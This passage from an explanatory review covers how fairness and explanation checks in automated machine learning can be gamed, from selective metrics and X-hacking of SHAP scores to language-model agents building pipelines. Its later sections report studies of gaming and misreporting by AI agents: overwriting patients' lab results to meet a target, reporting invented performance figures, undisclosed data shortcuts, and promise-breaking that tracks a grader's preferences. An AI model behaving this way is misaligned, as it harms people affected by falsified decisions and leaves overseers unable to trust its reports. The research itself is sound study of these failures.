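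More data from the same officers wouldn't reveal the error, because the test set would contain it too. The search would also rank this pipeline above one that approved the 20 misjudged people, since those approvals would count as mistakes when checked against the records. Weerts and colleagues therefore describe equalised odds as a measure that preserves bias in the data. They give the example of models that predict reoffending from arrest records, which cover only some crimes and may reflect biased policing. The COMPAS dataset, which appears in many of the experiments described above, has been criticised as a fairness benchmark because it lacks a connection to real outcomes in criminal justice.

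The selection-rate gap ignores the labels, so it would be 0.20 here and would reveal the problem. But it would also be 0.20 if the records were right and only 40 people in group B could repay. Forcing equal rates in that case would mean lending to people who will default or refusing people who will repay. The two situations produce identical data, so the lender has to find out how the officers made their judgements before choosing a measure. Weerts and colleagues suggest that search software could at least warn users when recorded outcomes differ sharply between groups.

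### How far better constraints go

Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness can't be automated. Choosing the groups, the measure and the data requires judgements about causes and consequences that an optimiser lacks the information to make. They still think fairness-aware AutoML helps, because it lets people with less technical expertise compare many models, shows the trade-offs and leaves more time for those judgements. They worry that users will trust a model more because a system recommended it. Perrone and colleagues, who built such a system, agree that people should choose the fairness definition.

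One defence of automated search is that most of these failures come from poorly specified constraints. This defence is strong in the case of levelling down, where Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the limit on the gap with a minimum rate for every group. If the lender required a true-positive rate of at least 0.80, refusing nine more people in group A would fail, because that group's rate would drop to 0.72. Approving nine more in group B would pass, with rates of 0.80 and 0.85. On the Adult dataset, raising the minimum selection rate first lifted women's rate to the level of men's and then lifted both. These results come from training data, so they show the kind of model the constraint favours, but not how well it carries over to new people.

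Other rules have a similar effect. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows that, in its model, giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a baseline, so that no group is worse off than it would be without a fairness rule. (The printed text has "better off", which would defeat the purpose.) For the lender, this baseline would also preserve the 12 loans in group A that will default.

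Protecting the better-off group can require a loss of accuracy or a larger budget. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that, for the same degree of equality, setting minimum rates usually reduces accuracy more than limiting the gap does. In *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), a study of environmental policy, the fair policy reduced the benefit to low-poverty areas. Keeping that benefit at the level the best policy achieved with a 20 per cent budget required a budget of at least 30 per cent. Matching the best policy at a 50 per cent budget required at least 60 per cent.

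Minimum rates also create a new loophole, since approving everyone gives a true-positive rate of 1.0 in both groups. Zietlow and colleagues warn about this and recommend measuring accuracy in the worst-served group instead. That works for the lender, because approving everyone is only 40 per cent accurate in group B, while the original pipeline is at least 76 per cent accurate in both groups. But it fails for rare outcomes. If 1 per cent of applications in each group are fraudulent, clearing every application is 99 per cent accurate in both. A fraud team would also need to set a minimum share of frauds caught and a cap on false alarms.

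Combining measures can therefore exclude constant models and much levelling down, and a search can optimise several measures at once. When Robertson and colleagues optimised performance and four fairness measures together, they reached trade-offs similar to those from separate searches. But each added measure can conflict with the others, and measures for smaller groups are noisier. Allouah and Duchi's leaderboard attacks also suggest that adding criteria gives a search more ways to score well by luck.

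Better constraints help least with decisions made before the search begins. If biased labels mark the wrong people as creditworthy, the error affects both a minimum true-positive rate and a limit on the gap between groups. The choice of project also comes before the search. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a city that could use machine learning to detect fraud in welfare applications or to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. A search could reduce the gap between groups in either model, but the city would still have to decide which one to build.

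## Searching over how fairness and explanations are measured

The searches described so far vary the pipeline and keep the check fixed. Before training any models, the lender picks a fairness measure and decides which groups to compare and which people to count. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the scores can turn a failing pipeline into a passing one without changing any loan decisions.

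Let e stand for one way of measuring the gap. An ordinary search needs a configuration λ whose gap is at most ε under one fixed e. If the person running the search can also choose e, the requirement becomes

min over e of gap(λ, e) ≤ ε

Adding another option for e can lower this minimum but never raise it. The pipeline in the opening example had a selection-rate gap of 0.18, an equalised-odds gap of 0.10 and an equal-opportunity gap of 0.05. With a limit of 0.05, it fails on the first two measures and passes on the third. A larger test set wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because all three numbers can be correct.

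### One model, 28 scores

Psychologists developed *multiverse analysis* after finding that researchers with the same data could reach different conclusions depending on how they prepared it. The method lists the reasonable options at each step, runs the analysis for every combination and reports all the results. Short and colleagues (2026) note that the choices between these options are often defensible but rarely have strong theoretical grounds. The grid of combinations resembles an AutoML search space, but multiverse analysis shows how much the results vary instead of returning the best one.

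Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to fairness. Their models use US census data to predict which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. They measure fairness by the equalised-odds gap by race, which is the largest difference between any two groups when there are more than two.

Their first study varied nine design choices, such as the learning algorithm, whether to drop the race and sex columns, how to group ages and incomes, and where to set the cut-off. The gaps across the 61,440 resulting combinations covered the whole range from 0 to 1. The gap correlated only weakly (0.15) with the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance that combines precision and recall.

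| Choice | Share of the variation in the gap |
|---|---|
| How to stratify the split into training and test data | 37.5% |
| The split and the cut-off in combination | 31.3% |
| Cut-off | 8.1% |
| Any other single choice or combination | under 1% each |

Stratifying a split means keeping the proportions of certain groups the same in both parts. When the cut-off labelled the lowest-scoring 10 per cent as having no public insurance, the average gap was 0.99 for splits stratified by outcome alone, and between 0.21 and 0.25 for the other three ways of splitting.

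Simson and colleagues were surprised by how much the split mattered. It probably mattered because it determines who is in the test set. The data include nine racial groups, and the smallest makes up about 0.01 per cent of the training data. If the proportion is similar elsewhere, a test set of 50,000 people would include about five members of that group, and one or two of them could determine the score. Each run also used only one split per splitting method. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other random seeds, and the same choices mattered about as much each time. But that would also happen if a different splitting method came out best in each run, so the choice of method may have mattered only because it changed who was in the test set.

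The second study kept every model and its predictions fixed and varied only the evaluation. There were three choices:

- **Grouping.** Compare every racial group separately, or compare White people with everyone else.
- **Exclusions.** Keep or remove the small groups that the design had already dropped from training.
- **Population.** Use the whole test set or one of six subsets, such as only Los Angeles, only San Francisco or only US citizens.

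Together these give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 scores per model. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. For 5.8 per cent, the lowest score was 0 and the highest was 1.

Simson and colleagues examined one model with a typical spread. On the whole test set, its gap was 0.64 when they compared every racial group separately and 0.02 when they compared White people with everyone else. Removing the two smallest groups, about 0.33 per cent of the data, roughly halved the larger gap. Across all 28 evaluations, the gap for the same predictions ranged from 0.02 to 1.00.

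Merging groups can game a fairness metric by hiding a gap, because opposite differences cancel. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of White applicants, 80 per cent of applicants from one minority group and 40 per cent from another minority group of the same size. The two minority groups together have an approval rate of 60 per cent, so the merged gap is zero, while the largest gap between separate groups is 40 percentage points.

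The high scores are not reliable either. Lum and colleagues' work on measurement noise implies that the largest gap among many small groups will usually overstate the true one, and a score of 1.00 in a single city may come from a handful of people. Simson and colleagues report the scores without confidence intervals, so readers can't tell real disparities from noise. Broden and colleagues (2026) warn that fairness audits that ignore this kind of variation can give a false sense of security. But even if much of the spread is noise, someone who wants a particular verdict can still pick from many scores.

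Simson and colleagues warn users not to pick the combination with the best fairness score. An AutoML tool would pick that combination if its search space included these options, which can happen without anyone noticing. For example, if some configurations drop applicants with missing incomes and the software scores each configuration only on the remaining rows, the search compares fairness gaps measured on different people. It can then favour a configuration that leaves out the people it treats worst.

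The log of an ordinary fairness-aware search is also a poor substitute for a multiverse analysis, because Bayesian optimisation concentrates on configurations with good scores. A random sample represents the whole space, and it can be small. In the first study, a sample of 1 per cent of the combinations, about 614, was enough to identify the most important choices, although its ranking of the minor ones was less reliable.

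### Choosing the attribute or the metric

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) describe two ways to get a desired verdict on a fixed model through selective reporting. *Intra-metric* fairness hacking means searching over attributes, such as age, sex or place of residence, while keeping the same fairness measure. *Inter-metric* hacking means searching over measures while keeping the same attribute. Simson and colleagues also use the term "fairness hacking" for changes to the evaluation, such as merging groups.

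To demonstrate the first kind, Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that is right 75 per cent of the time. The attributes are unrelated to the algorithm's errors. With two groups of about 50 people each, the difference in error rates has a standard error of 0.087, so about 50 of the 1,000 attributes should show a difference above 0.17 by chance. A critic could overfit statistically by reporting one of those as evidence of bias, and a company could do the same by reporting an attribute with no difference as evidence of fairness.

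They then trained a model on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much care patients use, and checked its fairness for 134 yes-or-no attributes. The table shows the results for race, with ordinary 95 per cent intervals and with Bonferroni-corrected intervals. The correction accounts for the number of attributes by dividing the permitted 5 per cent error rate by 134.

| Difference by race, percentage points | Estimate | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval |
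|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three differences are statistically significant before the correction, but only the difference in selection rates remains so afterwards. (The paper's text names the error rate instead, which doesn't match its own intervals.)

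Meding and Hagendorff recommend corrected intervals as a defence, and these do guard against false accusations of bias. But a company that wants to report no bias can exploit the correction by adding irrelevant attributes to the analysis, which widens the interval for race until almost any racial gap is statistically insignificant. Requiring the whole interval to lie within a fairness limit avoids this, because extra attributes then make the check harder to pass. Meding and Hagendorff also recommend deciding which attributes to test before looking at the data, which helps prevent both kinds of abuse.

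Choosing among metrics is harder to prevent, because metrics can give conflicting results even with unlimited data. In another simulation, the algorithm's accuracy differed by 0.7 between two groups, yet bias was not significant on three of 12 metrics. Suppose half of each group would repay, and the algorithm classifies 90 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B correctly, making both kinds of error equally often in each group. The true-positive rates are then 0.90 and 0.20, and the false-positive rates 0.10 and 0.80.

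- The average-odds difference is the mean of the two differences, +0.70 and −0.70, which is zero.
- The selection-rate gap is also zero, because the algorithm approves half of each group.
- The base-rate difference compares how many people in each group would repay, so it doesn't depend on the algorithm at all.

The equalised-odds gap would be 0.70, because the two differences can't cancel.

For race in the medical survey, four of the 12 metrics pointed to bias against White people and eight to bias against Black people. These counts reflect only the direction of each difference, and some differences may be noise. Different metrics also led to different conclusions in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, the risk score behind the dataset of that name. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants received medium or high scores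 more often than White defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. Both could be right because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of fairness hacking.

They recommend choosing the metric in advance and justifying the choice. They are less sure about reporting every metric. A full list can reveal hidden assumptions, but contradictory results need explaining. They consider remedies for inter-metric hacking to be at an early stage.

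### Searching for an acceptable explanation

Some compliance checks concern how a model reaches its decisions. A lender might have a rule that sex must not drive lending decisions, and test this by measuring how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions. Many such tests use SHAP values. A feature's SHAP value for one person is the amount it moves that person's prediction above or below the average prediction. The values for all features add up to the difference between that person's prediction and the average. A feature's average absolute SHAP value over many people measures how important it is to the model.

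Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (*X-Hacking*, 2025) showed that AutoML makes it easy to find an accurate model with a desired explanation. They used 23 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, including Adult and German Credit. For each dataset, they trained a random forest with default settings and noted its most important feature. They then ran auto-sklearn for an hour, with accuracy as the only objective, and looked for models that were more accurate than the random forest but did not rank that feature among their three most important.

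They found no such model in about a third of the datasets. In roughly another third, almost every more accurate model qualified. They could also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In data on heart disease, some models that beat the random forest associated greater height with higher risk, while others associated it with lower risk.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues built their own search to maximise accuracy and minimise the SHAP importance of a chosen feature. They ran it for 12 hours on each of 92 features, the top four from each dataset. For 20 of the features, neither Bayesian optimisation nor random search found an accurate enough model.

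They report that Bayesian optimisation was on average three times as fast as random search for most of the features. The figure seems to come from comparing how far ahead each method was when it did better. Bayesian optimisation matched random search's best result three hours earlier on average, while random search was ahead by about 55 minutes. Three hours is about three times 55 minutes, but that isn't a ratio of search times. If random search needed 12 hours to reach its best result and Bayesian optimisation matched it in nine, Bayesian optimisation would be only a third faster.

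The directed search found its first suitable model within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets. It took less than six minutes on 14 of those and 55 minutes on the other, German Credit. It did not find one within an hour on Adult.

These experiments set a low bar for accuracy, because a random forest with default settings is easy to beat. They also used SHAP values for only 100 people per dataset and did not recheck the selected models' explanations on other people. The winner's curse applies here too, so a feature's importance in a selected model may be higher among new people than among those 100. A search that limits SHAP importance could therefore overfit in the same way as one that limits the selection-rate gap.

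### Why the rule about sex can fail

A dataset is susceptible to X-hacking when its features contain overlapping information. Sharma and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which two features measured nearly the same thing. A model could rely on either feature without losing accuracy, so the search could shift importance from one to the other. Noisier measurements reduced this overlap and made the shift harder. If all the features are independent, changing a feature's importance also changes the accuracy.

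Suppose half of a lender's applicants are women, and 95 per cent of the women but only 5 per cent of the men work part-time. One linear model subtracts 10 points from a woman's credit score. Another ignores sex and subtracts 10 points for part-time work.

| | Model that uses sex | Model that uses part-time work |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance of sex, points | 5 | 0 |
| Average score gap between men and women, points | 10 | 9 |

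The second model meets any limit on the importance of sex, yet women lose almost as much. The result would also hold for new applicants, so this is another case of metric gaming. The lender could reduce the importance of sex to zero without a search by deleting the sex column. A search is useful when the rule concerns a feature the lender wants to keep, or when an auditor would object to a missing column.

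A limit on the selection-rate gap would be more likely to catch the second model, because it applies whichever feature causes the gap. But it wouldn't show whether part-time work is a legitimate reason to lower someone's score. To decide that, someone has to judge whether part-time work predicts repayment in its own right or only stands in for sex.

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, offer a way to measure the risk before choosing a model. Their open-source tool, ARSA ML, collects the models from an AutoML run that perform almost as well as the best one, then calculates

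XHack = 1 − (largest share of these models that agree on any one feature being in the top k)

If the feature that most often ranks in the top three does so in only 40 per cent of the models, XHack is 0.6. Across 28 datasets, AutoGluon mostly scored close to zero when the tolerance for lower performance was small, while another AutoML package, H2O, had higher and more variable scores. Woźnica and colleagues conclude that H2O's users face a considerably higher risk of X-hacking. Part of the difference may come from how they measured feature importance. For every AutoGluon model, they shuffled a feature's values and recorded how much performance fell. For H2O, they used a different method for neural networks, which could make the rankings seem to vary more between models.

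A low XHack score is also little help in checking a rule about one particular feature. A score of zero requires good models to agree on only one feature, although Woźnica and colleagues write that it makes manipulation impossible. If every good model ranks income in its top three features and half of them also rank sex there, XHack is zero, but the lender can still choose a model that leaves sex out of the top three. For a rule about sex, the lender should look at the share of good models that rank sex highly, which is part of the XHack formula.

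### Cherry-picking with and without intent

In the first X-hacking experiment, the software optimised only accuracy, so a person would have had to pick a finished model with a convenient explanation. In the second, the objective included the explanation. A compliance team could run the same search in good faith, believing that a low SHAP value for sex means sex has little influence. With the same data, objective and random seed, the team would get the same model as someone trying to deceive an auditor.

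As with d-hacking, the result can mislead without anyone intending it. Intent matters for assigning blame, and it affects what people report afterwards. A cherry-picker has a reason to hide the models that gave other explanations. A team acting in good faith can publish its whole search log, and an auditor could then see how many equally accurate models relied on sex. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice, so its frequency is unknown.

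### What an auditor can detect

Sharma and colleagues propose two methods of detection. In one, an auditor with access to the data could run a separate AutoML search, plot the SHAP results of the models it finds, and check whether the reported explanation is unusually extreme. This works best when few models support that explanation. Suppose 30 per cent of the good models rank sex outside the top three features. If a lender searched for one of them and reported its explanation, an auditor who flags only the most extreme 5 per cent would miss it. The plot would still show that the explanation depends heavily on the choice of model, which may be more useful than accusing the lender.

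The other method compares the steps in the lender's code with the steps the lender reported or with common practice in the field. This could reveal a false description or a strange preprocessing step. But X-hacking combines ordinary steps, each of which the analyst could defend, so the chosen pipeline may look normal.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether cherry-picking can be detected in a different kind of explanation. A *counterfactual explanation* tells people what would have changed the decision, such as a higher income. The same person may have many valid ones. In one of the paper's examples, a lender tells a rejected woman that she needed a higher income and two more years of work, although being a man would also have been enough. The lender had claimed to prefer explanations with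 the fewest changes, so it was cherry-picking.

Hinns and colleagues then simulated a provider that secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status in the Adult data. They gave the auditor the code, the random seeds and the stated rule of choosing the explanation with the fewest changes. The auditor would have found nothing wrong among the first ten people, but eight of the first 100 had received a worse explanation than the rule required. At that rate, an audit of ten randomly chosen people would miss the practice 43 per cent of the time, while an audit of 36 would be enough to detect it with 95 per cent probability.

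Cherry-picking was much harder to detect without the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each covering 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature, while the cherry-picked run had to avoid the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the cherry-picked run looked better because its explanations needed fewer changes on average. The random seed often made more difference than the cherry-picking.

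An auditor who can reproduce every reported result still can't rule out that the provider tried other methods and didn't report them. Likewise, rerunning the lender's final pipeline search with the same seed would confirm its fairness score but would not reveal that the lender had run 20 earlier searches with other seeds or group definitions.

Hinns and colleagues therefore put more trust in restricting the choices beforehand, with rules for setting seeds and shared standards for each industry. Simson and colleagues suggest publishing the scores from every reasonable evaluation of the final model. This takes little computation because it requires no retraining, and it would have shown the 0.64 next to the 0.02. Someone still has to decide which evaluations are reasonable. *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by Using Participatory Input* (2025) describes a way to narrow down such choices with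 input from the general public, during both development and evaluation.

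## Language-model agents that build and score pipelines

An AutoML search chooses among options its designers wrote down beforehand, while a language-model *agent*, a model that can read files, run code and act on the results, writes its own. If a lender asks for a loan model, the agent reads the task description, inspects the data, writes a program that trains and scores a pipeline, and revises the program many times. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), its job also includes understanding the metric and designing the validation procedure, which people normally settle before an AutoML search begins.

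Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe these agents as search algorithms. A language model drafts new programs, improves working ones and repairs broken ones, and a search rule decides which program to work on next. AIDE, the agent they started from, improves the program with the highest score so far. The loop is the same as in AutoML, but the search space contains any program the model can write, and each program calculates its own validation score, usually by five-fold cross-validation. Another language model reads the score from the program's output.

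The search can therefore also vary how it measures the fairness gap. The pipeline in the opening example approved 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 42 of 100 in group B. Suppose an agent's program drops people with incomplete records before scoring, including 24 applicants from group B whom the pipeline refused. The approval rate for group B becomes 42 out of 76, or 55 per cent, and the measured gap falls from 0.18 to just under a limit of 0.05. An AutoML tool with a fixed scoring function would have counted all 200 applicants.

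An agent also has an advantage over a fixed optimiser, which receives only a number. The agent can read why the lender has a fairness limit, and could notice that a pipeline meets the limit by making bad loans to group B.

### Validation and test scores on Kaggle tasks

Most measurements of overfitting by agents use MLE-bench, which turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks. It splits each competition's training data into new training and test sets and compares the agent's test result with the human leaderboard. Toledo and colleagues used 22 of the tasks, gave each agent 24 hours per attempt and counted how often its final program would have won a medal. Their best agent's program would have won one in 47.7 per cent of attempts.

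AIDE's validation scores kept improving during the search, while its test results levelled off and then fell slightly. To measure the effect of this gap, Toledo and colleagues selected the final program by its test score, which no real user could do. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Using test scores throughout the search raised it by 9.4 to 16.6 points, so most of the loss came from selecting the final program by validation score.

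These figures overstate the overfitting, because choosing the program with the highest test score favors programs that scored well by chance (the winner's curse). If a search produced 100 equally accurate programs, and their test scores had independent errors with a standard error of half a percentage point, the highest score would average 1.25 points above the programs' true accuracy.

A later study from Meta suggests that unreliable scoring caused much of the decline. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an agent on 30 MLE-bench tasks. In one, the agent made its own validation splits and reported its own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every candidate on the same tenth of the data, whose labels the agent could not see. The final choice was based on another hidden tenth. The table gives the average percentile rank on the human leaderboard,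 with standard errors of about four points.

| Time spent searching | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With fixed scoring, choosing the final program on the data that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched tenth of the data. If the search had seriously overfit, choosing on the search data would have been clearly worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky splits and faulty scoring code had misled earlier searches. In some runs, a bug produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data, so the search could make no further progress.

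Hambardzumyan and colleagues give good evidence against ordinary overfitting, but their experiment can't separate noise from metric gaming, because the second version fixed the split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents at the same time. They list the gaming of self-reported scores as one source of the gap.

The gap is smaller when one agent works continuously and keeps using the same validation code. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) found that a single 24-hour session lost 1.9 percentile points by choosing on validation rather than test scores, while restarting for each attempt and keeping the best one lost 6.8 points.

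| Average percentile | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three independent agents | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three agents exchanging messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Three independent agents produced better programs than one, but choosing among their programs by validation score lost about half the benefit. A likely reason is that each agent designs its own validation procedure, so the highest score may come from the easiest procedure. A lender that ran three agents and took the smallest reported fairness gap would have the same problem.

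Even within one task, validation scores are a rough guide to test scores. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), validation scores alone correctly predicted test performance 72.2 per cent of the time. But a difference between validation and test scores doesn't prove overfitting, since the test cases may be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, controls for this in a task about designing concrete buildings by comparing the agents' drop in score on hidden cases with the drop for the best-known designs. The agents' drop was larger by 0.107 points of reward (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.187), and about half of that excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden cases.

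### Agents that can read the validation data

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found almost no overfitting when agents could see only their validation scores. Those scores stayed close to scores on data the agents never used. The agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, worked for up to several hundred rounds on each of eight datasets, including a newer census-based alternative to Adult.

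Their explanation is that successful strategies are short. After each improvement, another model summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data, without access to the validation set. It came within 5 per cent of the original score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 improvements. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of particular people in the validation set.

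For a message of at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, the reproduced model's validation error differs from its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

√( ((B + 1) · ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, n = 50,000 validation rows and δ = 0.05, the bound is about six percentage points. With 300 rows it is 80 points, which guarantees almost nothing. The experiments are more informative than the bound, but their smallest validation set had 5,000 examples, so they don't show what would happen with a lender's 300 applicants.

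In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues let the agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. The agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on untouched data. This was a stress test, with smaller validation sets or added label errors in several tasks, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often such gaps occur in ordinary use. It does show that hiding the validation examples matters more than hiding the validation scores.

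### Undisclosed choices in automated research

An agent can also mislead users by leaving things out of its report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run experiments and write research papers about them. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the answers could not have been in the underlying language models' training data.

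To detect data leakage, the researchers reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels. A model that hadn't used those labels could then score at most about 80 or 70 per cent, so a higher score would suggest that the system had used them. Neither system used the test labels in any of its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 scored above the limit in five runs, including three at 100 per cent, because it had used only part of the data or invented easier data. Agent Laboratory did one or the other in two runs. Its papers did not disclose this, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't either.

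The test for metric misuse offered two equally valid accuracy measures and used label errors to make one look worse. Neither system consistently picked the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the instructions listed first. It reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs that listed it first, and usually reported both when the colour-based one came first. The AI Scientist v2 used neither in 16 of 40 runs, substituting measures such as training loss. If a lender's instructions listed several fairness measures, a similar system might omit the one that mattered, even if it did not favour measures that made the model look fair.

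The clearest failure was selecting experiments after seeing their test results. Luo and colleagues took groups of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment on training and validation had the worst test score, and asked each system to choose again. Each column of the table covers 200 trials.

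| Experiment chosen, per cent of trials | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best test score about half the time, whereas a system that ignored test scores would have made roughly the same choices both times. Its test set had therefore become another validation set. The reversed scores are artificial, and both systems date from 2025, but any agent that can see test scores while choosing what to report could make the same mistake.

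Readers would struggle to notice these problems from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect the four kinds of problem they studied, including a biased choice of benchmarks. The model was right 51 per cent of the time from the papers alone, no better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74 per cent of the time, but it still raised false alarms in 30 per cent of the sound projects.

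### Rules that conflict with a performance target

Careless design explains most of the failures in Luo and colleagues' experiments. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents also break rules they have been given. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, contains 40 simulated workplace tasks. Each gives the agent ethical, legal or safety rules and a performance target, along with files and scripts that often have loopholes.

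In one task, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The model MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the other 25 patients' laboratory results, which it described as probable data entry errors, and all 55 then passed the eligibility check. An agent with permission to edit group labels could similarly pass a fairness check by relabelling applicants until the gap between groups disappeared. The AutoGluon tutorial's mismatched labels had a similar effect by accident.

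Each task has one version that orders the agent to reach the target and another that only describes the benefits of reaching it. A panel of language models judged whether the agent had deliberately broken a rule. The table shows five of the 12 models.

| Runs with a serious violation, per cent | Target described | Target ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
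| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4 | 69.2 |

Across both versions, the rates ranged from zero to 62.8 per cent. Each figure in the table comes from about 40 runs, so the difference between 25.0 and 17.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 is only three runs. The large differences between models are more reliable. Newer models were not always safer. The rate rose from 6 to 21 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40 to 63 per cent between Grok 4.1 and 4.20.

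The violation rate depended heavily on context. Two tasks involved checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold, but the violation rate was 66.7 per cent when the agent was preparing a journal article and 4.5 per cent when it was preparing a grant renewal. A lender therefore couldn't assume that an agent that behaved well in one role would do so in another. Seven of the 11 models that broke the rules later judged at least 82 per cent of their own violations to be unethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most violations.

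Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and warn against reading its rates as estimates for real workplaces. They designed the tasks so that rules and targets would conflict, and no humans checked the language models' verdicts. A strict fairness limit could create the same kind of conflict if no honest pipeline meets it, as happened with the equalised-odds ratio in Esri's tutorial.

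### How training can favour the grader

Part of the tendency to pursue a score may come from reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that an automated grader scores highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The versions came from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

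| Runs in which the model broke its promise, per cent | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 coding tests, the model's coding style also followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely as training went on. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour, although safety training might reduce it in released models. Højmark and colleagues did not test fairness checks, but a model like this might treat one inside a pipeline search as another grader.

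### Agents with a fairness goal

In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, to build a skin-cancer classifier from more than 17,000 labelled photos, and gave them a fairness goal in words. They ran each agent seven times with each of four instructions. They then tested the classifiers on 656 photos from another collection, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and fairness by the difference in AUC between the best- and worst-served skin tones.

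| Instruction | What AIDE's pipelines did about fairness | What MLZero's pipelines did about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classifier | nothing | nothing, though about half used skin tone as a feature |
| Be fair towards skin tone | nothing | gave diagnoses different weights, regardless of skin tone |
| Minimise the AUC gap | 3 of 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 reported AUC by group |
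| Minimise the gap, with suggested methods | all 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 gave skin-tone groups different weights |

None of the instructions reliably made the classifiers fairer. Even pipelines that gave more weight to rare skin tones often did little better than chance on the darkest skin. Three pipelines written by experts performed better and were fairer.

The experts' pipelines used the AUC gap to decide which version of the model to keep, whereas the agents' searches mainly followed predictive performance. This suggests that a fairness goal has more effect when it is part of the score than when it is only part of the instructions. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the experts also prepared the data differently. The agents used older language models such as GPT-4.1 and had only 20 search steps, so newer agents may do better.

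Richter and colleagues also found that, before they repaired AIDE's code, some runs finished without successfully executing any pipeline, yet the agent still wrote a report with invented performance figures. A larger test set would not fix this problem, so a lender needs to calculate the fairness gap from the pipeline's decisions rather than rely on the agent's report.

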